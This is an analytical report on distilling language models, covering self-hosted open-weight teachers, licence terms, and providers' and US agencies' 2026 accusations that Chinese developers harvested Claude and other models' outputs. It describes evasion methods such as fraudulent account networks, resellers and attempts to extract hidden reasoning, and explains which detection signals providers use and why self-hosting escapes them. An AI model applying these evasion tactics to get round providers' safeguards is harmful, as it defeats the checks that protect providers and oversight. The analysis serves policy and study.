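# Self-hosted open-weight teachers and the limits of providers' distillation detection

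## What a teacher model does and who can see it working

Most AI developers now use "distillation" to mean training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The models are mostly large language models, which read text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell the models' answers through an API, an interface that other programs can query over the internet. Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and run.

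A developer who wants a teacher model can pay a company for answers or run an open-weight model privately. A company that answers queries can search them for signs of distillation, as Anthropic has done for its Claude models. Nobody outside can do that for a model running on the developer's own hardware. This matters partly because open-weight teachers have become good. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published its weights later that month. The newsletter Interconnects then estimated that open models were perhaps three to five months behind the best closed ones, down from the six to nine months people had previously been debating.

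### A worked example

A small maths problem might read, "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?" A weak model may well answer that the two are equal. A stronger one writes something like "Suppose the coat cost 100. After the cut it costs 80. The rise is 20% of 80, which is 16, so the coat ends at 96, 4% below where it began." The developer saves the problem and this solution as a pair, collects thousands more, and trains the student on all of them.

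The training goes token by token. The student reads the problem and the solution so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Say it has reached "20% of" and gives "100" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.3. The teacher wrote "80", so the training program nudges the student's parameters to make "80" likelier at that point. It works from a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the student's probability for the token that the teacher wrote. Here the loss is −log 0.3, about 1.2, and it would fall to zero if the student were certain of "80". Over a whole solution the losses add up:

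loss = −Σⱼ log *p*(*u*ⱼ | *s*, *u*₁ … *u*ⱼ₋₁)

where *s* is the problem and *u*ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the teacher's solution. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a model wrote the solution. The number 96 is of no interest in itself. The developer wants the student, after many such pairs, to take the second percentage from the new price on problems it hasn't met.

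### Text and token probabilities

The teacher also had a probability for every possible next token before it settled on one. At the very start of its solution it might have given "Suppose" 0.5, "Let" 0.3 and "Call" 0.2. The saved text keeps "Suppose" and throws the rest away, so SFT pushes the student towards "Suppose" as though "Let" had been a mistake. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match all of them:

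loss = −Σⱼ Σₖ *q*(*k* | *s*, *u*₁ … *u*ⱼ₋₁) log *p*(*k* | *s*, *u*₁ … *u*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *k* runs over every token in the vocabulary, *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. If *q* puts all its probability on the token the teacher wrote, the formula reduces to the one for SFT. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* traces this version to 2015 work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. It treats this version as the technical meaning of distillation and training on a stronger model's outputs as the colloquial one. The probabilities contain much more information than the text. The largest open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, so it gives about 248,000 probabilities at each position, where the text has one token.

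A closed API normally returns only text, so it technically allows only the first kind of training, on text. Some APIs have also offered probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens, but the full set is available only to whoever runs the model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing probability matching as "white-box" and saying that training on text "works black-box", meaning without access to the model's internals.

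This advantage is limited because matching probabilities token by token requires a student and teacher that split text into the same tokens. Lambert notes that this is part of why the method does well within a single company's family of models. A developer with K3's weights and a student from another family will usually train on the teacher's text instead, which can still work well. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on R1's written reasoning, without using probabilities.

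Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a student learns much more from that reasoning than from a final answer like "96". Closed APIs stopped returning the reasoning in full. According to Lambert, some developers responded by trying to recover the hidden reasoning, which is controversial, and others by using open models more often, since anyone who has the weights gets the whole trace. The big Qwen model begins every reply with its reasoning, and users can't turn that off. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the company's open-weight models, also lists the full chain of thought as a feature.

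### What developers generate

Worked solutions are only one product. Capability-building data generation means running a model to produce text, solutions, grades or scores that someone will use to train a model, and it takes several forms:

- **Rewritten pretraining text.** A model rephrases or expands web pages, textbooks or code, and the developer adds the result to the mass of text from which a new model first learns language.
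- **Worked solutions for SFT.** A teacher answers problems or carries out tasks, and the student learns to reproduce what it wrote.
- **Rollouts.** In reinforcement learning (RL) the model in training makes many attempts at each task, called rollouts, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.
- **Grading.** A model scores attempts, or picks the better of two answers, often against a written list of criteria.
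- **Filtering.** A model reads candidate data and picks out errors, duplicates and poor writing for the developer to discard.

Rollouts belong on the list because they also consist of running a model to make training material. They fit slightly awkwardly because, in on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher scores every token.

Models took over this work because they cost less and became reliable enough to do it. Lambert estimates that one human judgement of which answer is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. In Lambert's account, generated data became useful for this stage of training only with models in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, and the open-weight Llama 2 was too unreliable to write or supervise that data. Today's large open-weight models are well above that threshold.

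Datasets have also grown, mostly because a teacher has to write much more per prompt for reasoning data. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, by Lambert's figures, or some 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

### Four places to run a teacher

The page where anyone can download Qwen's biggest model recommends the company's own API for convenience, but it also gives commands for users to serve the same weights themselves. In those examples, queries go to "localhost", a computer's name for itself. The same weights can answer the same question either way, but the company receives the question only when the user goes through its API.

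If the teacher runs behind its developer's API, the developer receives every prompt, along with the customer's account and payment details. It can also act on what it finds. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate when the company asks to verify their identity and use, and let it suspend access for violations.

Open weights let third-party companies host a model and sell answers from it. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that relays queries to hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. These hosts see prompts as Moonshot would, but they have less reason to look for distillation because the model a customer might be copying belongs to someone else.

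A developer can also rent machines from a cloud company and install the model there. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they are renting and how heavily the chips are used. It doesn't handle the prompts as part of its service, but because it owns the machines, it could in principle find out more.

The last option is to run the teacher on the user's own hardware. A mid-sized teacher needs only modest hardware. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, according to the model's page, fits on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. K3 needs far more. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so at 80 gigabytes per H100 it would need about 20 of those chips just to hold them. But anyone with the computing resources can run K3 without interacting with its maker, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out.

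| Where the teacher runs | Who sees the prompts, besides the user | Who sees only the computing load | Who sees nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer's API | The developer | Any cloud company that rents machines to the developer | Other API providers |
| A third-party host of open weights | The host, and any service that relays the queries | Any cloud company that rents machines to the host | The model's developer, unless the host shares data |
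| Rented cloud machines | No one, in normal service | The cloud company | The model's developer and all API providers |
| The user's own hardware | No one | No one, apart from the power company's view of total electricity use | The model's developer, all API providers and all cloud companies |

The developer of a self-hosted open-weight model cannot see users' queries and no longer controls the model. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss model card that it cannot revoke access after release.

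### What the licences allow

The leading closed providers all forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. Anthropic bars use of its services "to train competing AI models". In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, except where the agreement allows it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban.

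Open-weight licences are much looser on this point. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights of its V4 models under the MIT License, a permissive licence with no clause about outputs. DeepSeek's API terms explicitly permit "training other models (such as model distillation)". Its 2023 licence, preserved in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue, was stricter and treated a model created by transferring patterns from the original's output as a derivative of the original. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with a usage policy and under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence with no clause about training on outputs.

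The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has no clause on training with outputs either, but it does have commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. The licence exempts internal use, which it defines as use that doesn't make the software, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties. A laboratory that trains a student on K3's solutions and keeps the student to itself is clearly exempt. The exemption is less clear for a large API company that sells access to the student, since one could argue that this makes K3's capabilities available to third parties.

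Alibaba's terms vary by model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has licensing limits. A user posted the Qwen Community License 1.0 on the discussion page of another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Like Moonshot's licence, it has no terms on training with outputs, requires companies that sell model access or AI assistants for coding and office work to get a separate licence, and exempts internal use.

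Where a model runs can affect which rules apply, as well as who can see it working. Databricks, a data and cloud software company, hosts Kimi models under terms that forbid customers to use them to train or distill competing systems, but someone who downloads K3 accepts no such term. A developer who distills from open weights in-house therefore generally breaks no contract and has no duty to tell anyone.

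### The problem for an agreement on training

A server generates training data in the same way that it handles ordinary use. This matters if governments agree to limit the training of new models and leave the ordinary use of existing ones alone, a natural place to draw the line because businesses and the public depend on using models and few of them train any. A server that runs K3 to answer the staff's coding questions and one that runs K3 to write solutions for a training set load the same weights and run the same serving software. The second builds capability only when someone trains a model on the text, perhaps months later and in another building. The text is easy to move, since 10 billion tokens take up roughly 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

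The limit would still apply in principle to the student's own training, but that training could fall below it, depending on where the governments set it. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), one pass over 10 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, some five thousand times as many. If the limit were near that level and counted only the fine-tuning run, the run would fall far below it, so the parties might want to cover the generation of the data too.

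With a closed teacher, a company handles the prompts, and a government could require it to look for distillation and report what it finds. A self-hosted model has no provider, so only the developer whose conduct the agreement is supposed to limit knows what the prompts were. Inspectors might visit the data centre, but the chips would be busy whether the output was going to users or into the next training set, and inspectors would need some way to tell which.

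## What providers have detected, and by what signals

Most of the public evidence about distillation from closed models comes from the companies that run them. The accusations began days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train R1 (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI began raising the matter privately around then, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A year later, three American companies published more detail within two weeks of each other.

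### The reports of February 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions through third-party services. The passages that reporters quoted describe methods but give no volumes.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed to aim at reproducing the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was under way. The company attributed such attempts to researchers and private firms around the world but named none of them. Mahmood, in written testimony to the same House committee, listed Google among the companies that have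 accused Chinese firms, but the Google report that the testimony cites doesn't single out any country for distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported the largest numbers. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a query and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these developers reached it through resellers.

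### The counts of September 2026

Anthropic's next report was much longer and covered seven Chinese developers. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, dates it to 10 September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has counts for five of the seven. The daily averages below are simple divisions that treat "May to July" as 92 full days.

| Developer | Window in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
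| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different lengths of time that the rows are hard to compare. For example, DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no count for the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax.

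Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, in a June letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba between April and June. That earlier count shouldn't be added to the 151 million exchanges, because both periods include May and June. The size of the increase is a bit puzzling. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges are missing from the letter's count. Even if that count stopped on 1 June, Alibaba would have had to average 2 million exchanges a day for the next two months to make up the difference. That is possible, since Anthropic puts Alibaba's peak at just under 3 million a day. It's also possible that Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba, in which case the counts grow with the investigators' work as well as with the traffic.

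An exchange in these counts isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't know how many. Alibaba also used Claude for research and engineering, including work on its training environments. The counts also don't measure how much a student gained. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Fox News in February that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

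### The US agencies' advisory

The US government took up the accusations in a memo of 23 April, in which the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memo, as Lawfare quotes it, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and, for most of them, listed the American models they believe the company used. Nearly all of these models are closed, although Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

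The agencies give an overall figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since late 2024. That is much vaguer than Anthropic's counts and, read literally, much smaller than the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported two days later for a single provider. The advisory also covers GPT, Gemini and Grok, and it names StepFun, which neither of Anthropic's reports accuses.

It is hard to tell how far the advisory independently confirms the companies' findings. According to CyberInsider, it mentions that MiniMax redirected its activity to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published the same detail in February. The agencies presumably have their own intelligence, but at least part of the advisory seems to rest on the companies' earlier findings.

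The agencies' and Anthropic's accounts of which Claude models Moonshot used are difficult to reconcile. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had said much the same in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). But Anthropic's September report says the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Only one of the misuse cases in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only developer Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

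The dates for DeepSeek have a more serious problem. The agencies list twelve models from which, they say, DeepSeek distilled data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out later:

- Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and two Gemini 2.5 previews that spring
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July
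- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September

None of these can have contributed to the first R1 or the first V3. The agencies may be using the two names loosely, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing versions of V3 through the rest of that year. That would explain most of the list, but not why a window that closes in mid-2025 includes a model from late September. DeepSeek may well have distilled American models at some point, but the list isn't evidence of how it built the first R1.

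SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies say the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness" but present no direct evidence of state direction.

### How the detection works

A single fake account looks much like a real one, so investigators look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as though one program were splitting a workload among them. The US agencies also recommend looking for groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details.

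Every request also comes from an internet address and carries metadata, meaning technical details about the request and its origin. Anthropic used these details to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and it matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Resellers make this harder because the provider sees the reseller's address instead of the customer's. Anthropic has responded by identifying a reseller's whole network of accounts and then working out which organisation is behind the traffic, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

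Volume and timing are also signals. The agencies tell providers to watch for consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, new accounts that reach their limits immediately, and automated use around the clock. Timing also helped Anthropic identify MiniMax, because the traffic matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

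The prompts themselves are another signal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anyone might send one such prompt, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, someone is probably building a dataset. Anthropic has trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect these patterns and attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning.

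Providers also share what they detect. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which is critical of the American campaign, describes a mechanism that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up to coordinate this sharing.

All of these signals depend on the teacher's answers coming from a provider. A developer that runs the teacher on its own hardware produces none of them:

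| Signal | What a provider needs in order to have it | What happens with a self-hosted teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account and payment links | A customer who registers and pays for answers | The developer downloads the weights once and needs no account to query them |
| Network data | Requests that cross the internet to the provider's servers | Requests stay on the developer's internal network |
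| Volume and timing | A record of each account's requests | Only the developer's own servers have a record |
| Prompt classifiers | The text of the prompts | The text never reaches the classifier |
| Partners' reports | Another company that serves the same customer | No other company answers the queries, so partners have none to report |

Providers can also use countermeasures only when they serve the model's answers themselves. Anthropic can demand proof of identity, block requests and return a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and the agencies suggest that providers quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers.

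Even on a provider's own servers, detection is incomplete. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account doesn't always point to one developer. SenseTime obtained some of its data by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so ordinary users had sent the queries. False positives are also possible. SecureWorld points out that a large business customer, or a researcher running a benchmark, can look very much like a distiller.

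### When only part of the work goes to a closed model

Several of these developers used Claude for one step in a longer process. A mixed pipeline like this limits what a detection can show, because the provider sees the step it performs and little of the rest.

Xiaomi is the clearest case. It ran its own model, MiMo, for customers, many of whom used it for coding. It saved the full requests and MiMo's responses, then replayed those sessions through Claude to produce material for SFT and RL. Xiaomi also used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner examples, rebuild the software environments where the coding had taken place, and judge the quality of some answers. Anthropic could read the MiMo sessions that Xiaomi replayed because they were part of the prompts. It had no access to the sessions Xiaomi did not replay, or to whatever else MiMo was generating for training.

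Zhipu used Claude largely for quality control. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to it during ten days in June, most of which cleaned up reasoning text that Zhipu had already collected from Claude. Anthropic therefore saw both the collection and the cleanup. Zhipu also had Claude judge model outputs, score and filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. In another project, Zhipu created cybersecurity challenges from public datasets, sent them to another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the responses, so the two companies served different parts of one pipeline.

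DeepSeek had done something similar on a smaller scale. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek was asking Claude to score answers against written criteria and using the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A provider might see only a small part of such a pipeline. In a hypothetical example, a developer's own model makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 coding problems, or 1.6 million in all. Automatic tests settle most of them, and the developer sends the 80,000 doubtful ones to Claude for a grade. Anthropic can read those 80,000 and may well guess that another model wrote them, but it has no record of the other 1.52 million. If the developer moved the grading to an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would see none of the attempts, and the pipeline would still produce 1.6 million.

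Developers can also mix models in the service they sell. DeepSeek, like Moonshot, relayed some of its customers' requests to Claude, selecting from people who used DeepSeek's models through other companies' coding tools. 林 sensibly points out that judging how dependent the two companies were requires knowing what share of all requests they relayed and how much the outside data contributed to their models. Anthropic can't know the share, because it sees only the relayed requests, and Klein has conceded that it can't measure the data's contribution precisely.

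### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed reported that, as of publication, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations. After the advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

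The Chinese government has said more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Commerce Ministry's July response to the claims about Kimi K3 as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries. The ministry went further on 9 September in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying that the allegations had no basis in fact or law and that the United States was politicising a normal commercial matter. It also objected to American AI companies' user agreements, which it considers unfair because of their broad geographic restrictions. The Foreign Ministry rejected the advisory as well, but The Next Web observed that its rejection addressed none of the allegations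 against particular companies and did not dispute the account of how they routed their requests.

That leaves the providers' detailed findings mostly unanswered. This is weak evidence that the findings are right, since a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to keep quiet either way. The providers are also interested parties, because they compete with the companies they accuse. They have published conclusions and selected examples, but not the logs outsiders would need to check the counts. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company appears as both victim and hero.

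Other critics accept that the distillation happened but dispute what to call it. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard practice begins, and noted that Anthropic had settled a copyright case over its own training data. Caixin Global (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who says that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which would explain why the American companies have lobbied instead of suing. It also reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers in a joint letter of 24 July not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised extraction. Klein told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. A general defence of distillation doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fraud, concealment and breach of its terms.

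The Commerce Ministry's charge of double standards is better supported as a description of what developers do. The ministry says American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and it cites those companies' own research reports as evidence. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight and have licences that permit distillation, so the American companies were often doing nothing wrong.

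## What a detection count implies about generation elsewhere

The number of exchanges that providers detect depends on how much data developers generate in total, how much of it they get from closed APIs, and how much of that the providers notice. Let *G* be the number of training examples that developers generate by every route over some period, *c* the share that comes from closed APIs, and *d* the share of those that providers detect. The number detected is then

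*D* = *d* × *c* × *G*

Suppose providers detect 10 million examples, and this is half of what developers took from them (*d* = 0.5). Developers then took 20 million examples from closed APIs. The total depends on *c*:

| *c* | Examples from closed APIs | Examples from elsewhere | Total (*G*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 million | none | 20 million |
| 0.1 | 20 million | 180 million | 200 million |
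| 0.01 | 20 million | 1.98 billion | 2 billion |

Providers would report the same 10 million in every row. Since *d* can't be more than 1, that count means developers took at least 10 million examples from closed APIs. The count puts no limit on the third column, which covers self-hosted teachers, open-weight models on third-party hosts and the developers' own unreleased models.

The minimum for distillation alone is lower, since some exchanges never become training data. If 3 million of the 10 million exchanges were coding help or requests relayed for customers, the minimum would be 7 million.

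Better detection wouldn't narrow the range for *G*. A provider could estimate *d* by running mock campaigns against itself and counting how many its investigators catch. That would give it a good estimate of *c* × *G*, but it can't separate *c* from *G* without knowing what developers generate on their own machines.

The US agencies overlook this in their September advisory. According to CyberScoop, they write that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, and they infer this from the campaigns' scale. But scale is *c* × *G*, and "core" is a claim about *c*. Twenty million examples would be everything in the table's top row and 1% in its bottom row, though a small share could still matter a great deal if those examples taught something the others couldn't. By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*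 (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how widespread the practice is across China. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but calls distillation "far from the only factor". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

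The detected amounts are large. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model, had about 20 billion tokens. But the article says it is hard to know how much untracked data the same companies generated.

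### Silence from providers

Providers have reported nothing about most AI developers. A likelihood ratio is one way to measure how strongly this absence of reports counts for or against a hypothesis. It is the probability of there being no reports if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of there being none if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

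Suppose Anthropic notices and reports half of all distillation campaigns against Claude. If it has reported none by a particular developer, that is modest evidence that the developer didn't run one. The probability of no report is 0.5 if there was a campaign and 1 if there wasn't (ignoring false accusations). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of a campaign at one in three.

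Anthropic has no way to notice if the developer generated a large dataset with a self-hosted teacher, so Anthropic's silence is equally likely whether or not the developer did this. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the silence doesn't change the odds that it did.

A lack of detections is no evidence about self-hosting either way if self-hosting and closed-API use are unrelated, but they may be related. Suppose half of the developers who run campaigns against Claude are detected. If a developer clearly had a strong teacher, and it was equally likely to be Claude or a self-hosted K3, the lack of a detection should raise the probability of self-hosting from one half to two thirds. But ambitious developers may do more of both. If 60% of large-scale self-hosters also run campaigns against Claude, compared with 20% of other developers, the probability of going undetected is 0.7 for the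 self-hosters and 0.9 for the others, and the lack of a detection lowers the probability of self-hosting from 50% to about 44%. It can therefore be slight evidence against self-hosting, but only for someone who already knows how the two are correlated, and nobody has published figures on that.

Even for closed APIs, where a provider's silence is some evidence that a developer isn't distilling, it can mislead. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, published on 16 June 2026, Xu (2026) argued that independent Chinese developers distil because they are short of data, while those inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, need it less. Xu allowed that the large companies might be distilling too, but reasoned that Anthropic would have said so if it had caught them. Anthropic accused Alibaba later that month, over a campaign that had run from 22 April to 5 June, according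 to Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. It accused Xiaomi in September, over traffic from March and April. Both campaigns had taken place before Xu's article was published.

### Two lists and their overlap

Statisticians do have a way to estimate how many cases nobody has found. It is called capture–recapture and comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of people or companies. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ names, with *m* names on both, the estimated total is

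*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The US agencies named six Chinese developers in their advisory, and Anthropic named seven in its September report. Five developers are on both lists, all those the agencies named except StepFun. The estimated total is 6 × 7 / 5, or 8.4. Together the lists name eight developers, so by this calculation they are almost complete.

That would be reassuring if the method's assumptions held. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applies the method to two databases of infections, lists four assumptions: the population is clearly defined, researchers can match cases reliably, the databases are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing in each. The agencies' and Anthropic's lists aren't independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and the advisory repeats at least one of Anthropic's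 findings. Copying increases the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. For example, if the agencies had taken three of the five shared names from Anthropic, their list without those names would have three names, two of them shared, and the estimate would be 3 × 7 / 2, or 10.5.

The method fails for developers that use only self-hosted teachers. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda* states that every member of the population must have a "non-zero probability of encounter", and these developers have no chance of appearing on any provider's list.

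Suppose 20 developers distil from closed APIs, and two providers each independently identify half of them. Each list has ten names, with five on both, and the formula correctly gives 20. Now add 100 developers who use only self-hosted teachers, for a total of 120. The lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 20. A third provider's list would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 120.

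*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (2004) shows that detection data can't identify a population's size when some individuals are easier to detect than others. It calls the problem "obvious" when some individuals can't be detected, but shows that it persists even when everyone has at least some chance of detection. A more complicated model doesn't solve it. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that models that fit the same data identically can give arbitrarily different totals, because each depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data. It recommends publishing no estimate when there is no suitable assumption.

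The method also can't estimate how much data developers generate, because each exchange goes to only one provider. An exchange with Claude can't also be on OpenAI's list, so the overlap between the lists is always zero and the formula would have to divide by zero. At best, pooled lists could give the number of developers who distil from closed APIs.

### What developers were willing to pay

A better argument for learning something from detections is that the accused companies paid resellers and risked sanctions when they could have downloaded open-weight teachers for free. Anthropic reports that one of them used over twelve thousand requests just to test ways of obtaining Claude's reasoning, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. They seem unlikely to have gone to this trouble for something they could get from a model they hosted themselves.

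Let *v* be how much more an example from a closed teacher is worth to a developer than one from an open-weight teacher, and let *k* be how much more it costs, including the risk of punishment. A sensible developer buys the closed example only if *v* > *k*. If *k* is positive and the developer still buys, *v* must be positive too, so the closed teacher must have been better for the developer's purposes. Self-hosting would then be an imperfect substitute, and cutting off closed APIs would slow developers down, however much data they generated elsewhere.

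Alibaba is the best case for this argument. It makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, so it had both a good open-weight teacher and somewhere to run it, yet Anthropic attributes its largest measured campaign to Alibaba. What developers asked for also fits. Anthropic said in February that all three campaigns had targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which it listed as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. (Agentic work is work in which a model carries out a task over many steps.)

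The weak point is the assumption that *k* is positive. Uren reports that access to Claude in China sells for 70 to 90 percent below the official prices, partly because resellers exploit free sign-up credits and sell their customers' logs. At 80 percent off, a closed model with five times the list price of an open one costs the same. Open weights are free, but American export controls make the chips that run them scarce in China. Interconnects describes APIs as a way for companies short of chips to get more computing power, and says that getting access to "banned" models is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A developer whose own chips are all busy might buy Claude's answers even if they are no better than Qwen's.

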